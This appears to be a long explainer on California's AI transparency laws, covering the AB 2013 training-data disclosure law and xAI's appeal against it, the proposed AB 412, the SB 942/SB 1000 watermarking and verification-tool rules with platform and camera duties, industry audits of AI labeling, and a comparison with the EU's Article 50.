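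xAI also argued that the law is too vague for companies to tell what it requires. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it couldn't tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He added that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He left other questions for later, including whether a developer must describe systems it licenses from someone else, because xAI hadn't alleged that it operates any.

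Bernal was right that "dataset" is an ordinary word in the industry, but xAI's complaint about length is harder to dismiss. OpenAI and ECJ interpreted the same sentence as requiring very different things.

Bernal refused to block AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that it would probably succeed. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but the state Justice Department told Insurance Journal (2026) that it "celebrates this key win".

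### The appeal

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed within two weeks. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on July 15 that a factual disclosure that helps consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech", a phrase that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes.

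Several groups filed briefs for California the following week. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and organizations joined, compared the summaries to ingredient labels on food. It argued that artists care whether a developer paid for its data, and parents care whether their children's chatbot learned from datasets known to contain child pornography. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, also took California's side in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

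AI researchers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in another brief that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the questions used to test it, which makes its scores look better than they should.

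xAI replied in September that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is a difficult question for California, because the twelve items are only a minimum. The state has also argued on appeal that the summaries help people see where a model's biases might come from. This is a reasonable thing for a customer to want to know, but it brings back the subject that Bernal had found absent from the law.

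The judges could also separate the items that go too far from those that don't. Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit did this with another California disclosure program, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

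The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction and was still undecided on November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad First Amendment ruling could endanger other AI disclosure laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief comparing the summaries to food labels, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

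AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. Popular AI found that the state Justice Department had requested money to monitor and enforce it, but no enforcement action was known by December 2026.

### Too revealing or too vague

The companies and their critics object to opposite readings of "high-level summary". If OpenAI's page is enough, AB 2013 threatens hardly any trade secrets, but the public learns very little. If the law requires a named list of sources for every model, the public would learn much more, and xAI would have more reason to fear its rivals. The attorney general could narrow the dispute by saying which reading he intends to enforce. He had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote in January, and none was known by December.

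Judging by the summaries posted so far, the critics have the better case. "Publicly available data" may be an accurate description, but it is too vague for a parent to learn whether a model was trained on a particular tainted dataset, or for a researcher to check whether the training data included test questions. Hattingh suggested that companies could give some details to regulators instead of the public, which would protect real trade secrets but wouldn't help a customer choose between two chatbots.

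Companies also want secrecy because naming a source can help its owner sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Even a developer that expects to win such a case would rather not pay to defend it. But this is a weaker reason for the public to accept secrecy than protection from rivals, since it shields unlawful copying at least as much as lawful copying.

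The European Union requires more detail. Its template covers one model or model family at a time and requires large developers to list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content scraped. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows this template, so the company could presumably write a summary for each model in California too.

### AB 412 and the question of individual works

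Neither AB 2013 nor the European template gives an illustrator a way to check whether one of her drawings is in a developer's training data. AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data and disclose them to copyright owners. Under the original text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), an owner who didn't receive the required list or notice could have sued for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. AB 2013 gives copyright owners no such right.

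EFF opposed AB 412 as a threat to small developers. It argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), republished by Techdirt, that the bill required information that often doesn't exist. There is no complete register of copyrighted works, and a picture copied across the web may carry no trace of who made it. This objection is much weaker against AB 2013, because a developer usually knows where it got a dataset even if it can't name the owner of everything in it.

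OpenAI also opposed requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, argued against the requirement to legislators in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). He pointed to the company's contracts with news organizations such as the Associated Press. Such contracts are of little use to an illustrator whose catalog is too small to license.

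In July 2025, legislators postponed AB 412 until the following year, according to EFF's *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025). They took it up again in 2026 and were still considering it in June. The legislative session ended on August 31, and the bill is not known to have passed.

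## The law on marking AI-made images, video and audio

Unlike AB 2013, which concerns training data, the Transparency Act concerns the output of AI systems. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so providers don't have to mark an AI-written essay or fake product review. Text is harder to mark. In its June 2026 analysis of SB 1000, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that watermarking standards for images and video had progressed, but it was "far less clear" how to watermark text.

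### What providers must do

SB 1000's final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires covered providers to put a latent disclosure in any image, video or audio that their systems create or alter. The mark must convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
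- whether the system "created or altered" the content

SB 1000 added the last item, and its wording is ambiguous. It could require the mark to show only that AI was involved, or also to show whether AI created the content or altered it. The second reading would be much more useful, because a viewer could then tell an invented scene from a retouched photograph.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. People can defeat every current method with some effort, so that exception will probably matter a lot in court. A provider that relied on metadata alone would have a weak defense, because watermarks that can survive a screenshot already exist.

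The original law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), required latent disclosures only in content that a system created. Since September 30, an AI tool that replaces the sky in a real photograph must mark the result too. Minor modifications are exempt, including cropping, resizing, sharpening, converting the file format, removing background noise from audio, and changing brightness, contrast or color. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), the advocacy group that sponsored AB 853, asked for more precise descriptions of these edits. The request was reasonable, because a change of color could turn a protester's blue flag red.

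Providers must also offer a free disclosure verification tool. A user uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool reports whether the provider's system made or altered the content, along with any system provenance data it finds. Other software must also be able to query the tool. Since September 30, a provider can send users to another company's tool instead, if that tool meets the same requirements and can read the provider's marks. A tool needs to recognize only one provider's output, so a negative result from Google's tool doesn't rule out that Midjourney made the image.

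SB 1000 removed the duty to offer a manifest disclosure, a label that people can see or hear. Under SB 942, users could choose whether to include the label, so a scammer could have left it off.

Morrison Foerster pointed out that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment by removing television, streaming and film, leaving only video games. This will probably affect few studios, because the duties fall on the makers of AI systems, not on film companies that use them.

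### Licensees, assistive technology and penalties

A provider that licenses its AI system to other companies must tell them about their obligations when it grants the license. If it later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the attorney general. SB 942 had required providers to revoke the license within 96 hours. The new procedure gives licensees a chance to correct a mistake, but it applies only if the provider learns of the modification, and providers have no duty to monitor their licensees.

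Systems that primarily serve as assistive technology are exempt until January 1, 2029. Disability Rights California had argued that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech, and that a mark could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Becker worried that a permanent exemption would attract bad actors, so the exemption is temporary, and a provider that falsely claims it must pay $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. But from 2029 the mark must state whether the system is assistive technology, which is very close to the disclosure Disability Rights California wanted to avoid.

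Covered providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders owe the $5,000 penalty for each day that any other violation continues. The daily rule does not mention download sites or licensees, so a site that knowingly offered an unmarked model for a year might owe $5,000 or much more, depending on how a court counted the violations. SB 1000 also ended any lawsuit already filed over conduct that the new version allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

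### Platforms, download sites and cameras

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute. Under the final text of AB 2713, their interface must show whether this data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or recorder, and must name the system or device. Users must be able to inspect the system provenance data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading it. Platforms may not knowingly strip that data or a digital signature if keeping it is technically feasible.

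A platform doesn't have to judge whether an unmarked image is AI-made. It can also ignore data that doesn't follow or work with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, argued in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that providers might adopt new kinds of marks that platforms never read. SB 1000 therefore requires marks to follow or work with "widely recognized industry standards". That wording differs slightly from the test for platforms, so a watermark could conceivably satisfy the provider's duty and still leave platforms free to ignore it.

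From the same date, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars download sites, such as Hugging Face, from knowingly making available an AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This rule is hard to apply to open models, because marking is often a separate step in the software that anyone with the code can delete. A site that hosts the original model with the step intact appears to comply, even if people delete that step after downloading. If someone uploads the altered version and the site finds out, the site has to take it down.

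From January 1, 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default add latent disclosures that give the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and fits widely adopted specifications. These disclosures would give real photographs some evidence of their origin, but they will take years to become common because people can keep using their old cameras.

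### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose in March 2027 a man uses a commercial image generator to make a picture of a Fresno polling place on fire. He crops it on his phone and posts it on a social network with 50 million users, where a voter wonders whether it's real.

The company behind the generator must embed a latent disclosure in the picture. The Transparency Act puts no duties on the man, because he merely uses the AI system. The picture could lack the disclosure from the start if he ran an open model on his own computer with the marking step deleted, or used a foreign service that ignored California law.

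The law imposes no duty on anyone when the man crops the picture in an ordinary photo app. If the app supports the C2PA standard for signed metadata, it can add the crop to the record and sign the new version. An app that doesn't support it may discard the record or keep one that no longer matches the picture. An invisible watermark would be more likely to survive. The man could also use software designed to remove watermarks. The version of AB 853 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) would have banned companies from offering such software, but the final law doesn't.

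When a user posts an AI-made picture, the social network must check it for provenance data. If the signed record has survived, the network must show that the picture is AI-made, name the generator and keep the data attached as far as is technically feasible. If only a proprietary watermark has survived, the network may be able to ignore it. If nothing has survived, the network complies without showing anything.

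The voter can check the network's information about the picture and, if it names a generator, confirm this with that provider's verification tool. Otherwise, she has to guess which company's tool to try. The right tool is supposed to recognize the picture despite the crop, because the exemption for minor modifications covers only edits that the AI system itself makes. But negative results from five tools would not show that the polling place had burned.

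The law should therefore work fairly well for AI pictures that people share without trying to hide their origin. If someone uses a screenshot to hide a picture's origin and deceive voters, the law's effectiveness depends almost entirely on how durable the watermark is.

### What the critics wanted and what they got

Industry groups opposed AB 853 in 2025 mainly because they thought the technology was not ready. TechNet (2025) told legislators that groups such as C2PA were still developing the standards, and that it was too early to add duties before SB 942 had taken effect. The Consumer Technology Association made the same complaint about timing. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, thought fixed technical requirements would be especially hard on small companies and new entrants.

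Governor Newsom signed the bill, but in his signing message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he noted concerns about implementation and user privacy and asked for a follow-up bill in 2026 on technical feasibility.

The 2026 bills largely addressed the privacy concern. SB 1000 bars providers from collecting more personal information through their verification tools than the law requires. The tools may display personal information found in a file only if the person it concerns has agreed after being warned that it cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. AB 2713 makes clear that platforms need not keep or display personal information. A provider that kept suitable records might still be able to trace a file to the account that made it, because each file contains a unique identifier.

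AB 2713 also resolved a complaint from copyright owners. AB 853 had let platforms comply by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached, which the owners feared would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Users now download only the data, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content.

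Small developers fared much worse under SB 1000, which removed the threshold that had protected them, partly so that the law would reach people who download and modify open models. Becker argued that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model, which is true for OpenAI but not necessarily for a student who adapts a free model over a weekend and puts it online. Being allowed to use someone else's verification tool will help, but the student still has to find one that can read the model's marks.

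Device makers got most of their concessions before AB 853 passed. The bill's author delayed their duties, and amendments in September 2025 removed several other duties, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The July version would have required a camera to show when it was adding provenance data and to make its secure hardware available to other companies' apps. TechNet still called the remaining duty commercially impractical, especially for devices sold to businesses, but the 2026 bills did not change it.

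By June 2026, TechNet had moved to "support if amended" on SB 1000, and the bill had no registered opposition. The group still wanted an exemption for AI systems sold to businesses, which the final law doesn't contain. It had also complained in 2025 that platforms couldn't tell whether they were responsible for content embedded from other sites, and AB 2713 does not resolve this.

The remaining dispute is about visible labels. The Senate committee reported concerns that such labels are easy to fake, and Becker feared that people would assume any unlabeled picture was real. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, cited reports that pedophiles label real abuse images as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere. CITED replied that a visible label is still the easiest way for people to learn where content came from, and that in most cases its benefits outweigh the risk of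 misleading them. It pointed to a Washington State law that keeps the option of a visible label. From January 2027, notices on large platforms will serve part of the purpose CITED had in mind for labels, but someone who receives an AI-made voice message from a supposed relative will get no warning.

### Practice before August 2, 2026

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38 percent of the AI image generators they examined had adequate watermarking. No marking law applied to these companies yet, so the figure is a baseline and not a measure of compliance.

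Platforms often failed to label AI content even when it came from companies that had promised to mark it. Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested five platforms. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67 percent of the posts. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images. Labeling also depended on the tool used to make the content and the device used to upload it. Most platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

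Part of the problem was that companies used different kinds of metadata. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to add C2PA records to images from its AI app. It used a field from a standard maintained by IPTC, a news industry body. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-made, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC's standard probably counts as a widely adopted specification, in which case all of these platforms will have to read the field starting in January.

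These results weaken the claim that the standards were too immature to use. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. He has an interest in wider use of such standards, but LinkedIn and Pinterest had already labeled two thirds of the posts without being legally required to.

### Practice after August 2

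By the time the law took effect, OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI had added C2PA records or SynthID watermarks to their output, according to a Tech Times report cited in HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50*. Tech Times found neither mark in Midjourney's images.

Verification tools were less common. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with more than a million monthly visitors, the law's threshold at the time. The sample included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and TikTok, as well as makers of AI avatars and audio. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public tool. Only one company had a tool that correctly identified all the test images from its own generator.

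Seven of the 13 tools were missing, a poor start for a law that had given companies almost two years' notice. SB 1000 has since made it easier to comply by allowing third-party tools, so some of these companies may no longer need their own. The failures of the existing tools are more worrying, because each company controlled both the generator and the detector and was checking only for its own marks, which is much easier than recognizing AI content in general. A journalist who got a negative result from one of these tools could wrongly conclude that the company's system hadn't made the picture.

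### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it. The rules began to apply on the same day as California's, and according to Indicator, all providers offering products in the EU had to make their content detectable by December 2. Like California, the EU exempts AI that only assists with standard editing.

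The European rules are broader because they also cover text and require those who use AI systems to make deepfakes to disclose this clearly. The Transparency Act puts no such duty on users. A voluntary code of practice gives the technical details of the European rules. Indicator counted 82 signatories to its section on marking, all of which agreed to build a detector. The experts who led work on that section said that California's law had been "instrumental" in negotiating it and that the two sets of rules are aligned. Their statement appears in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. The title gives the law's effective date a day early.

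Large companies can face much higher fines in the EU than in California. The maximum EU fine is 15 million euros or, if greater, 3 percent of a company's global annual turnover, though smaller companies face lower limits, according to HaystackID. In California, a provider that lacked a verification tool for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million if each day counted as one violation.
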